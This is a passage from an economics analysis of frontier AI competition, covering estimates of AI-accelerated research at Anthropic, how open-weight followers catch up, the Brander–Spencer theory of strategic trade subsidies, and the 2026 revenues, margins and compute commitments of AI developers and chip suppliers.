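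*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how the team spent 11 weeks examining test results for released and unreleased models, data on computing and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewing about 15 employees. Its estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed. The team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

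Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it "could accelerate other AI developers". That reason is some evidence about leads, since it implies that Anthropic thinks competitors could catch up faster if they knew what it knows.

Doubling the pace of AI progress takes far more than doubling researchers' output, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Capability depends on both training compute and methods, so if compute grows no faster than before, methods must improve two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, research labour must become four to nine times as productive, the square of the required speed-up in methods. New ideas also get harder to find, which raises Cotra's rough estimate to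 ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, though people may overrate a tool that helps them write code they would otherwise not have bothered with. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same acceleration by hiring more people, however many. If she is right, a follower without comparable models could not make up for them with a larger staff.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the share that METR credits to AI. When AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to buy more computing for their experiments, and METR's point about training compute does not cover this. Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher:

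software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Labour must become 3.5 times as productive to double progress if research compute stays the same, but doubling labour is enough if compute also doubles. After allowing for such an increase in compute, Tadepalli estimates that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration.

The difference between these two accounts matters for competition because a follower with money can buy compute but not a model that its rival refuses to release. By the same formula, a follower with equal labour and half the leader's research compute would still make software progress at 73 per cent of the leader's speed.

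Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) estimates that its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. An earlier experiment tested whether Claude could choose a good next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

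The share of work that AI leads is a poor measure of speed, because a company could hand over many tasks without finishing the important ones sooner. In a document published in August, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version of that document. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

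All these figures compare Anthropic with its own past. Showing whether its lead is growing would require the same measurements from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the Chinese developers, and no outsider has published them. The closest comparison is a variant of METR's estimate that includes other developers' models, which lowers the acceleration from about 2 to 1.4. Perhaps the frontier as a whole has sped up less than Anthropic has, or perhaps Anthropic began from behind and some of its acceleration was catching up. Mowshowitz also points out that someone looking only at public models could reasonably conclude there had been one sudden jump and no lasting change of pace.

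### How followers catch up

Goldstein and Salib call the opposing force "fast following", in which a company spends much less to release a model that would have been at the frontier several months earlier. Training costs halve every eight months, so waiting four months saves only about 29 per cent. More efficient algorithms alone therefore can't explain how companies with a fraction of the leaders' budgets stay only three or four months behind.

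Published methods partly explain how followers catch up. Grogan lists three publicly documented techniques that made the Chinese developer DeepSeek's V3 model cheap to train. The model has 671 billion parameters (the adjustable strengths of its internal connections) but uses only 37 billion at a time. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic at low precision, and it chose a ratio of text to parameters close to one that other researchers had already found efficient. Grogan concludes that large-scale pre-training gives no lasting advantage, and cites DeepSeek's R1 model, which matched OpenAI's o1 for a reported training cost below $6 million. However, R1 came after o1, so its low cost shows how cheaply a follower can match an existing model and is weaker evidence about the cost of going first.

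A follower can also send many questions to a leader's model and train its own model to produce similar answers, a practice known as distillation. This saves much of the work of finding out what good answers look like. The leader can make copying harder, for instance by blocking suspicious accounts, but can't easily prevent it because it has to answer questions to earn money.

How much Chinese developers rely on distillation is disputed. The columnist 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, describes a burst of accusations from Anthropic, OpenAI and US security agencies in the autumn of 2026. After the American companies strengthened their defences, Chinese developers released little of note for about two months, and critics took this as a sign that they depended on distillation. In October the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a clear improvement on Kimi K3. 佘 considers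 this a direct counterexample, and Moonshot says that K3's gains came from its own changes to the model's architecture. The release shows that Moonshot could make progress with the defences in place, but because the new model builds on the old one, it is still unclear how much earlier copying had helped.

Open weights make it even easier to follow the leader. A company that downloads an open-weight model can adapt it without paying for pre-training or asking its developer for permission each time. A developer whose own model is worse than the best open-weight model can switch to that model and build on it. A company with enough chips therefore doesn't have to be much further behind the leader than the best open-weight model is.

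### How far behind the followers are

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this lag with the Progress Index, a common scale from the testing company Artificial Analysis. For each open-weight model, he measured the time from the first day a publicly available proprietary model had reached the same score to the day the open-weight model's weights became public.

| Open-weight model | Developer | Lag when the weights came out |
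|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta (US) | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek (China) | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot (China) | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot (China) | 64 days |
| Ergo | Amazon (US) | 175 days |

On 3 December 2026, the highest-ranked open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. The overall leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, had 368, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier. This lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until a better open model appears. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind the leading models, about three months further back than Kimi. Other estimates of the open-weight lag are similar. Epoch AI put it at four months in June, and a report by Mozilla gave the same figure for Chinese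 open-weight models, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

The gap is less steady on another measure, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that in October the index scored Kimi K3.1 Pro at 55, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, all at 53. By early December, it trailed the best closed models by 11 to 12 points, according to *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026). Changes in the tests could explain part of the difference, but new closed models also came out in between. The measured gap therefore depends partly on whether a leader or a follower has just released a model.

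The measured gap also depends on the choice of benchmark. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* against using one set of tests for every period, because each test reflects the concerns of its time. They also say that nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, whereas Kimi K3 can do many of the programming tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow. If so, R1's 130-day lag understated how far behind it was in practice, and the practical gap has narrowed more than the table suggests.

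The table offers a rough test of whether AI-assisted research is already lengthening the lead. METR dates Anthropic's acceleration from October 2025, and both Kimi models came out after that with shorter lags than R1, so there is no sign so far of a growing lag behind public models. But as Raschka notes, developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If the leaders now wait longer to release their best models, the true lag could be growing even though the lag behind public models is shrinking.

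### Changes of leader and customers who switch

The lead has changed hands many times since 2023, when GPT-4 was clearly ahead. In March 2024, Anthropic briefly led the LMSYS ranking, in which people compare two models' answers. Google DeepMind took first place that August, and OpenAI regained it with an update, as it had after earlier losses. By November 2024, Anthropic was fourth. In September and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released new leading models within weeks of one another, and in early December Anthropic was first on the Progress Index.

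An early lead has thus not secured first place for any one company, but the group at the top has been more stable. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were all among the top four in late 2024 and were still competing for first place two years later. Their advantages may be large enough to keep most other companies out of the group but too similar for any of them to get far ahead of the others in it. There are still many followers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 50 notable AI models from the United States in 2025 and 30 from China.

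In November 2024, Korinek and Vipra found that OpenAI had lost its technical lead but still had a significant lead in users and income. They attributed this to its early start. Habit and stored conversations give people a reason to stay with a chatbot even when a slightly better one exists.

Businesses seem to switch more readily. A survey by the investment firm Menlo Ventures found that Anthropic led among corporate customers by mid-2025, with 32 per cent of use (Gülen, 2025, *Anthropic leads enterprise LLMs with 32% market share*). Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, but later revenue figures also put Anthropic ahead. Its annualised revenue was $65 billion in July 2026, while OpenAI's was just over $40 billion in August, according to *Financial Times* figures cited by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*. OpenAI had lost first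 place in sales despite its early lead in customers.

Programmers can switch suppliers in minutes. Willison tried Kimi K3.1 Pro on the day it came out, using a command that works with any service that accepts requests in OpenAI's format. Buyers also do not always switch to the best model. Fireworks, which runs open models for customers, was processing 40 trillion tokens a day by August 2026. Cloutier and colleagues put this at twice the volume OpenAI's service for programmers had handled at the end of March.

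Fast growth also limits what a leader gains from loyal customers. Todd estimates that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 4.7-fold in 2025. If every existing customer had stayed with the same supplier and spent as much as the year before, they would have provided only 21 per cent of that year's revenue. The other 79 per cent was new spending, which the developers had to compete for. Loyalty will be worth more to a leader once growth slows.

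## When does it pay a government to subsidise its own firm?

A government can subsidise a domestic firm to try to win an industry's rents for its own country. Taxpayers fund the subsidy, so a gain to the firm isn't necessarily a gain to the country. In 1985, Brander and Spencer showed how an export subsidy could still bring in more than it costs. Their result depends on how the foreign competitor responds, and fairly small changes in the assumptions remove or reverse it.

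### The Brander–Spencer model

Two firms, one in the home country and one abroad, make the same product and sell all of it in a third country. The home country has no buyers, so it can gain only through its firm's profit. The home government first announces a subsidy of s dollars for each unit exported. The two firms then choose their outputs at the same time, as in Cournot's model.

Let x be home output and y foreign output, in millions of units. The price is a − Q, where Q = x + y, and each unit costs c to make. Writing A for a − c, the home firm's profit in millions of dollars is

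x(A − x − y + s)

The home firm's best output is (A + s − y)/2 and the foreign firm's is (A − x)/2. Both conditions hold when

x = (A + 2s)/3 and y = (A − s)/3

Each dollar of subsidy raises home output by two-thirds of a million units and lowers foreign output by one-third of a million. Since the subsidy only moves money from taxpayers to the firm, the country's net gain is home output multiplied by the margin between price and unit cost, which is (A − s)/3:

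W = (A + 2s)(A − s)/9

This is largest when s = A/4. If A is $12, the best subsidy is $3 a unit.

| Subsidy per unit | Home output (m) | Foreign output (m) | Home firm's profit ($m) | Cost to taxpayers ($m) | Home country's net gain ($m) | Foreign firm's profit ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| $3 | 6 | 3 | 36 | 18 | 18 | 9 |
| $6 | 8 | 2 | 64 | 48 | 16 | 4 |
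| $9 | 10 | 1 | 100 | 90 | 10 | 1 |

The $3 subsidy costs $18 million and leaves the home country $2 million better off after that cost. The foreign firm loses $7 million, and buyers in the third country pay $1 less per unit. The home country gains nothing from a $6 subsidy and loses from a larger one.

The country gains only because the foreign firm cuts its output. If that firm had kept making 4 million units, the home firm would have responded to the subsidy by making 5.5 million. The margin would have fallen to $2.50 and the country would have netted $13.75 million, less than with no subsidy.

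The home firm cannot force this retreat by itself. It could announce that it will make 6 million units, but if its rival believed this and cut back to 3 million, the home firm would earn more by making only 4.5 million. The rival can work this out, so it has no reason to believe the announcement. With the subsidy, 6 million is the home firm's best reply to 3 million, so the announcement becomes credible.

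When the firms' costs differ, the best subsidy is a/4 − c/2 + c*/4, where c* is the foreign firm's unit cost. In the example, the best subsidy rises to $4 if the home firm's unit cost is $2 below its rival's, and falls to $2 if it is $2 above. Brander (1995) points out in *Strategic Trade Policy*, a survey of the field, that firms that need help to compete are therefore the least attractive to support. Politicians usually argue the opposite, that an industry deserves help because it is struggling.

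### A subsidy that keeps a rival out

A subsidy can earn a much larger return if it drives the rival out of the market. Krugman (1987) illustrated this in *Is Free Trade Passé?* with a market for 150-seat aircraft that has room for only one profitable producer. Boeing and Airbus each decide whether to produce, and they sell only to other countries. The table shows their profits above a normal return on capital, in arbitrary units.

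| | Airbus produces | Airbus stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **Boeing produces** | Boeing −5, Airbus −5 (+5 with the subsidy) | Boeing 100, Airbus 0 |
| **Boeing stays out** | Boeing 0, Airbus 100 (110 with the subsidy) | Boeing 0, Airbus 0 |

Without a subsidy, whichever firm commits first gets the market. If Boeing has a head start, it produces, and Airbus stays out to avoid a loss. Now suppose that, before Boeing commits, European governments promise Airbus 10 if it produces. Airbus will then make money whatever Boeing does. Boeing foresees this and stays out, so Airbus earns 110, including the subsidy. Europe's net gain is 100.

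Krugman made these numbers up, and the outcome is sensitive to them. Suppose Boeing had lower costs and would earn 5 even with Airbus in the market. Boeing would then produce regardless of what Airbus did. Airbus would still enter to collect the subsidy, but Europe would pay 10 for a firm that earned only 5, a net loss of 5. Europe would lose the same amount if it announced the subsidy after Boeing had committed to producing. A government that misjudges the rival's costs or the timing can therefore lose money instead of gaining 100.

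### When firms compete on price

Brander and Spencer's result reverses if firms set prices instead of quantities, as Eaton and Grossman showed in *Optimal trade and industrial policy under oligopoly* (1986). The government should then usually tax its own firm's exports.

Suppose total sales are fixed at 8 million units. Each firm sells 4 million if their prices are equal, and takes a million units from its rival for every dollar it charges less. Without government action, each charges $4 above unit cost and earns $16 million, as in the earlier example. If the government taxes the home firm $3 a unit, that firm raises its price to $6 above unit cost, and the foreign firm responds by raising its price to $5 above unit cost. The home firm sells 3 million units and keeps $9 million after tax. The government collects $9 million in tax, so the country earns $18 million in total.

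A $3 subsidy would instead start a round of price cuts. The home firm would charge $2 above cost and the foreign firm $3, and the home country would net only $10 million. The next table compares the home country's net gain, in millions of dollars, under the two kinds of competition.

| | No intervention | Subsidy of $3 | Tax of $3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms choose quantities | 16 | 18 | 10 |
| Firms choose prices | 16 | 10 | 18 |

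The tax works because the foreign firm responds to the home firm's higher price by raising its own. The foreign firm earns $25 million and gains more than the home country does. Buyers pay for both gains. The home firm's profit after tax falls from $16 million to $9 million, so it would have good reason to oppose the policy that is best for its country.

Eaton and Grossman also showed more generally that, for a country with one firm that exports everything it makes, the best policy depends on the difference between how foreign firms actually respond to the home firm and how it expects them to respond. If its expectations are correct, the government cannot improve on the firm's choices and should not intervene.

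The case for a subsidy can return if firms have to build capacity before they set prices. A firm that can make only 4 million units gains nothing by undercutting its rival, because it has no more units to sell. Prices then settle at the level where buyers take everything the two firms can produce, so choosing capacity is much like choosing a quantity. A firm that expects its rival to build more will build less, so subsidising one firm can again lead the other to build less.

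Maggi (1996), in *Strategic Trade Policies with Endogenous Mode of Competition*, modelled the range between Bertrand and Cournot competition. The outcome moves from Bertrand's to Cournot's as capacity limits become more important. Maggi found that subsidising capacity can raise the home country's income anywhere in this range, so it is a safer choice than an export subsidy for a government that doesn't know how its firms compete.

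The case for research subsidies may be similarly robust. Spencer and Brander's *International R&D Rivalry and Industrial Strategy* (1983) models firms that choose their research spending before their output. Research lowers production costs, and a firm does less of it when it expects its rival to do more, so a subsidy has the same effect as in the export model. Kyle Bagwell and Robert Staiger later found that firms respond to each other's research this way even when they then compete on price, provided that research lowers expected costs without making them more uncertain. International trade rules forbid export subsidies but leave more room for research subsidies, and Brander suggests this may be why governments use research subsidies more.

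### Who gets the money?

Even when firms compete in quantities, a subsidy can benefit someone other than the country that pays for it. Krugman considers a market with room for four or five firms, where free entry removes nearly all profit. The economist Avinash Dixit summed up this problem by asking, "Where's the rent?" A subsidy in such a market goes to foreign buyers through lower prices.

Suppose each firm in the first example has a fixed cost of $4 million. The market then supports five firms, each selling 2 million units at $2 above unit cost, just enough to cover its fixed cost. If the government offers every domestic firm a subsidy of $2 a unit, new domestic firms enter until the price has fallen by $2. Six domestic firms then supply the whole market and still only cover their fixed costs, while taxpayers have paid $24 million to lower the price for foreign buyers.

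The outcome is better if the government can restrict the subsidy to one existing firm. That firm doubles its output to 4 million units, one foreign firm leaves, and the price stays the same. The country nets $4 million, compared with nothing before. Free entry is thus most damaging when new firms can also claim the subsidy.

A country with several established exporters gains less from a subsidy, because it also makes them take sales from one another. In the original example, the home country does best when its firms make 6 million units in total. One firm needs a subsidy to reach that output, but two domestic firms facing one foreign firm would reach it without help. Three would make 7.2 million, so the government should tax their exports to reduce their output. With equal costs and this kind of demand, a subsidy pays only if the country has no more firms than the rest of the world.

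Taxes and foreign shareholders can easily eliminate the rest of the gain. Raising a dollar of tax costs the economy more than a dollar, because taxes discourage work and investment. Brander cites estimates of $1.17 to $1.56 per dollar raised. At $1.17, the best subsidy for a single home firm falls from $3 to just under $1, and the country's gain falls from $2 million to about $0.3 million. Above $1.33, which is well within the range of estimates, no subsidy is worth paying.

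Foreign shareholders have a similar effect. The $3 subsidy raises the home firm's profit by $20 million. If foreigners own a tenth of the firm, they receive $2 million of this, which is the country's entire gain from the subsidy. If they own more than a quarter, even a small subsidy leaves the country worse off.

A subsidy can also draw skilled people away from other profitable industries. Dixit and Grossman studied a country where several exporting industries share a fixed number of scientists. If every industry needs scientists in proportion to its output, one can expand only if another contracts. If the industries are also alike, subsidising them all equally achieves nothing. The government can gain only by moving scientists to the industries with the most foreign profit to capture. The constraint is looser if scientists can move between countries. David Ulph and Alan Winters found that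 research subsidies became attractive because they drew scientists and engineers from abroad.

### What the government has to know and promise

To choose the right subsidy, a government needs to know the industry's costs and demand and how its firms compete. The firms know more about this than the government does and have reasons to mislead it. The best subsidy is larger for a low-cost firm, so a firm gains by pretending that its costs are lower than they are. The government can partly solve this problem by offering a choice of schemes, designed so that low-cost and high-cost firms prefer different ones, but designing them also takes knowledge of the industry.

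The government must also act before the firms do and keep its promise. Once the rival has retreated, the government may be tempted to save money by cancelling the subsidy, and a rival that expects this will not retreat. A different problem arises when the firms act first. A former chairman of the US Export-Import Bank, which subsidises foreign purchases of American goods, told Congress that exporters such as Boeing set their prices before the bank decided how much to help. In Carmichael's 1987 model, such an exporter raises its price because it knows that the government will offset the increase, and the country would do just as well without the programme.

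Foreign governments can respond too. If both countries subsidise, both may end up worse off than if neither had.

Lobbying is a further danger, because the firm gains ten times as much from the $3 subsidy as the country does. The firm would gain even more from a $9 subsidy, which would leave the country $6 million worse off than with no subsidy. Krugman expected such lobbying to succeed often, since each firm has a great deal at stake while the cost to any one taxpayer is small.

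### Estimates from aircraft, chips and cars

Economists have tried to measure these gains by calibration. They take figures such as unit costs and buyers' price sensitivity from outside sources, adjust a model of the industry until it reproduces actual sales and prices, and then change the policy in the model. This shows what the policy would do if the model were right, but does not test the model.

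Commercial aircraft seemed the ideal case, because development is expensive and the world market supports very few producers. European governments supported Airbus in several ways. Klepper, an economist at the Kiel Institute of World Economics, describes exchange-rate guarantees that protected German Airbus when the dollar fell below 1.80 Deutschmarks and were due to pay it about 240 million marks in 1990.

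In 1988, Richard Baldwin and Krugman simulated the entry of the Airbus A300, assuming that the world market could support at most two producers. The United States lost from European support for Airbus, while countries that made no such aircraft gained from lower prices. Europe lost if airlines responded strongly to price and gained if they responded weakly, but in the latter case most of the benefit went to European buyers of air travel and aircraft. Lower prices mattered more than captured profit in both cases, so even the case where Europe gained is weak support for the Brander–Spencer argument.

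Klepper's own calculations were less favourable to entry. Aircraft makers learn as they build, and in his model doubling total production could lower unit costs by up to 20 per cent. When a new producer entered, each firm built fewer aircraft and so learned less. Producers lost more from entry than buyers gained from the extra competition.

Learning also mattered in semiconductors. Baldwin and Krugman studied the 16K memory chip, whose price fell from $46 in 1976 to less than a dollar by 1984 as factories learned to produce fewer faulty chips. A protected home market could give Japanese firms the experience to export cheaply. Baldwin and Krugman estimated that Japan's trade barriers were equivalent to a tariff of about 26 per cent. In their model, no Japanese industry would have emerged without this protection, but it left Japan as a whole worse off. Protection brought too many firms into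 what was essentially a natural monopoly, so each made fewer chips at a higher cost, and Japanese buyers paid higher prices.

Two assumptions weaken this finding. Baldwin and Krugman could not observe the trade barriers, so they inferred the 26 per cent by assuming that American firms competed the same way in Japan as at home. They also assumed entry would reduce every firm's profit to zero, which left no profit for Japan to capture. The study is stronger evidence that modest protection can create an industry than that such an industry can never pay for itself.

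Dixit's study of the American car market gives the clearest idea of how much a country can gain. He calculated that the best combination for the United States in 1979 was a tariff of $408 on each Japanese car, which then cost about $4,000, and a subsidy of $611 on each American one. The country would have gained $309 million, less than 1 per cent of the $33 billion total benefit it got from the industry.

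Even the direction of the best policy was uncertain. Krishna, Hogan and Swagel used the same cost data but allowed for differences between car models within each country, and concluded that the United States should have subsidised Japanese imports. Krugman argued that the gains from intervention were probably too small to justify the political risks, and recommended free trade as a rule of thumb. These estimates are consistent with his view, though none covers an industry in which a subsidy gave one country the whole world market.

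### Benefits beyond profit

Apart from any profit it captures, a subsidy may also pay by encouraging research that firms neglect because much of the benefit goes to others. Other countries lose from this only if the knowledge stays inside the country that paid for it. Krugman thought knowledge was most likely to stay there if it spreads by personal contact, as in Silicon Valley. He also warned that nobody knew whether a dollar of semiconductor research was worth ten cents or ten dollars to other firms.

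Network effects provide a similar argument, since buyers ignore the benefit they bring to other users and too few of them join. Hashimzade and Sun (2026), in *Revisiting Strategic Protectionism in Network Markets*, added this effect to a model with one firm in each of two countries. All the buyers live in the home country. Both governments subsidise their own firm's research, and the home government can also tax or subsidise imports. Leaving out production costs, the price of the home firm's product is

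p = a + r − (1 − b)q − mq*

where r is the improvement in quality from research, q is the firm's own sales and q* is its rival's. The strength of the network effect is b, and m measures how closely the two products compete. At b = 0.5, the price falls only half as fast as the firm sells more, because each new user makes the product more attractive to the others.

If the products don't compete (m = 0), the foreign government has no profit to take from its rival and should pay no subsidy. The home government should still pay 1/(1 + 2(1 − b)) of its firm's research costs, which is a third without network effects (b = 0) and half at b = 0.5. The subsidy is worthwhile because it benefits domestic buyers, an effect the original Brander–Spencer model left out.

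When the products do compete, the result depends on both b and m. With weak network effects, the two governments' policies reduce the countries' combined welfare. With moderate network effects, the home country gains more than the foreign country loses. Both countries can gain if network effects are strong and the products are sufficiently different. If the products are even weak substitutes, both gain only if the home government subsidises imports instead of taxing them. When Hashimzade and Sun set m at 0.25, a moderate degree of competition, the foreign country lost at every strength of network effect they considered.

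Subsidies do more good when they pay for better products than for cheaper production. Better quality attracts buyers directly, and each new buyer attracts others, whereas lower costs attract buyers only through lower prices.

Hashimzade and Sun chose their numbers to illustrate the model and did not fit them to any industry. Their model is also static, and they considered only cases in which both firms keep selling. Their analysis therefore cannot show what happens when a subsidy gives one firm an early lead that network effects make permanent. A government's gains, and its rivals' losses, could be greatest in that case.

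## Are there profits in frontier AI for a government to capture?

Brander and Spencer's subsidy moves rents from a foreign firm to a domestic one, so it works only if there are rents to move. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together were still spending more than they earned. But their chip suppliers were already very profitable, and investors were paying prices for Anthropic's shares that make sense only if the company later earns large profits.

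### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn

Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026, when it applied to sell shares to the public, and added third-quarter results on 2 November. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports those results. OpenAI's figures come from investor documents seen by the Wall Street Journal, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026).

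| 2026 | Anthropic, Q2 | Anthropic, Q3 | OpenAI, Q2 | OpenAI, Q3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6bn | $17.0bn | $6.7bn | $10.0bn |
| Adjusted operating profit | about $2.2bn | about $2.5bn | −$10.1bn | −$10.9bn |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% | −150% | −109% |

The adjustments make both companies look more profitable by leaving out pay in shares, which came to $2.6 billion at OpenAI in the third quarter, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). Anthropic also leaves out non-cash donations. Without the adjustments, Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and lost $567 million in the third. Its lead in revenue is probably smaller than it looks, because OpenAI counts only its own share of some sales through partners.

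Anthropic's net loss for the first nine months of 2026 was far larger, at $104 billion. But Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) attributes $94 billion of it to an accounting charge on financing agreements. The charge arose mostly because notes that convert into Anthropic shares had become more valuable, so it does not show whether selling models is profitable.

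Investors valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion when it sold $81 billion of shares in November (Krudy, 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*). At the third-quarter rate, its adjusted profit is about $10 billion a year, or 0.7 per cent of that value. To give investors a 10 per cent return from profits alone, Anthropic would have to earn $150 billion a year, and more if the profits took several years to arrive. The share price is therefore evidence that investors expect rents, but not that Anthropic already earns them.

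### Serving one model and developing the next

A developer can make money on the model it sells but lose money overall, because it is already paying to develop the next one. Epoch AI separated the two for GPT-5, which was OpenAI's main model from August to December 2025. In those four months OpenAI took in about $6 billion and spent $4 billion on inference, a gross margin of roughly 30 per cent. Staff, marketing and administration took nearly all of the remaining $2 billion. Research and development in the four months before the launch had cost another $5 billion.

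At $2 billion every four months, GPT-5 would have needed ten months on sale to repay even that research spending, with nothing left for staff or marketing. Google's Gemini 3 Pro arguably overtook it within three months. The calculation slightly overstates GPT-5's research cost, since some of the research also helped later models, but it leaves out everything OpenAI spent on research before April 2025.

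Anthropic's margins on serving customers seem much higher. 许 reports in *SemiAnalysis解读Anthropic招股书* that the research firm SemiAnalysis put its gross margin on inference at 85 per cent. According to the investor research site Sacra, Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 1.72 times its total spending on computing and infrastructure, which implies spending of about $9.9 billion. If the 85 per cent margin held in that quarter, about $2.5 billion of this went to inference and the other $7.3 billion to research, training and other uses. The split is rough because nobody outside the company knows exactly which costs the 85 per cent leaves out.

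Economists call income of this kind a quasi-rent. It is more than the company needs to keep serving customers, but some or all of it repays earlier research. A government that treated the 85 per cent margin as rent would badly overestimate what it could capture. If Anthropic stopped its research, it could keep earning the quasi-rent only until followers caught up, which at present takes a few months.

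Anthropic has also committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that $69.8 billion falls due by the end of September 2027 and $447.5 billion by the end of 2030. Between those dates the payments average about $116 billion a year, about 70 per cent more than Anthropic's annualised third-quarter revenue. The $895.4 billion excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion of expected payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

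Customers have made no comparable promise, and Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that they can leave at any time. But those who were already customers a year earlier were spending about nine times as much by the third quarter.

### Where the profit is now

The companies that supply computing to developers earn much more. The next table gives operating profit as a share of sales. The suppliers' figures come from their annual accounts and are older than the developers'.

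| Company | Home | What it sells | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASML | Netherlands | Lithography machines, which print circuits on chips | 32% (2024) |
| TSMC | Taiwan | Chip fabrication | 46% (2024) |
| Nvidia | United States | Chip designs and finished AI chips | 62% (year to January 2025) |
| Amazon Web Services | United States | Cloud computing | 37% (2024) |
| Anthropic | United States | Models | −3% (Q3 2026) |
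| OpenAI | United States | Models | −109%, adjusted (Q3 2026) |

Part of an operating margin has to reward the investors who paid for factories and equipment, so not all of it is rent. That part takes up a larger share of the margin at TSMC, whose factories are extremely expensive, than at Nvidia, which leaves fabrication to others. Amazon's figure also covers a great deal of computing that has nothing to do with AI. Even so, Nvidia's margin is hard to explain without substantial rent. ASML also has market power, because it is the only maker of the machines that print the finest features on advanced chips.

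Profits from applications are the hardest to judge. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (Gertz and Kilcrease, 2026) treats the profitability of both models and applications as an open question, whereas chip companies have already gained a great deal from the boom.

Owning a frontier developer may not be the best way to profit from frontier AI. SpaceX owns xAI and also rents computing clusters to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month, according to inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude*. In October, SpaceX reported its first profit as a public company, which Parekh (*AI*, 2026) credits to its AI business.

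### How a subsidy leaks abroad

Suppose a government gives a domestic developer $10 billion to build a data centre. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) estimates that chips and other equipment account for about 80 per cent of a data centre's cost. If the country imports them, about $8 billion goes abroad. The country gets the equipment in return, but if the foreign suppliers keep 60 per cent of the price as profit, as Nvidia roughly does, $4.8 billion of the subsidy becomes foreign profit.

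If domestic companies had supplied the equipment, that $4.8 billion would have stayed in the country, and the data centre would have cost the country as a whole only $5.2 billion. Because the equipment is imported, the cost is the full $10 billion, so the developer has to earn almost twice as much from foreign customers, after running costs, before the country breaks even.

More of a subsidy goes to chip makers when chips are scarce. If chip makers can't increase their output and every buyer's government gives its developer an extra $5,000 to spend on each chip, the price rises by $5,000. Each developer gets the same number of chips as before, and the chip makers receive the whole subsidy. A government that subsidises alone does better, since its developer can outbid foreign ones, but the subsidy still raises the price its developer pays.

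The United States loses less than other countries because Nvidia's profit is largely American, though profits from fabrication and lithography go to Taiwan and the Netherlands. A government in Europe or the Gulf that buys Nvidia chips for its own developer is also subsidising an American company.

### Do developers compete on price or on capacity?

An export subsidy is likely to backfire if developers compete mainly on price, but it has a better chance of working if they compete mainly by building capacity. There is evidence of both kinds of competition.

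Dina reports that "aggressive price cuts" helped OpenAI's sales recover in the third quarter. Anthropic said that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Without these reductions, its revenue would have grown by $6.0 billion instead of $5.4 billion. The price of a given level of performance falls much faster, by about 50-fold a year according to an Epoch AI estimate cited in Dubach's *AI Models Are the New Rebar*.

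That last figure is weaker evidence of price competition than it seems, because the cost of providing the same performance has also fallen steeply. Customers also keep moving to better models. SemiAnalysis estimated that about 80 per cent of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue came from models released since April. Old capabilities can therefore become almost free while the newest ones carry a high margin. If developers sold identical products and had plenty of spare chips, the undercutting Bertrand described should have quickly removed an 85 per cent margin.

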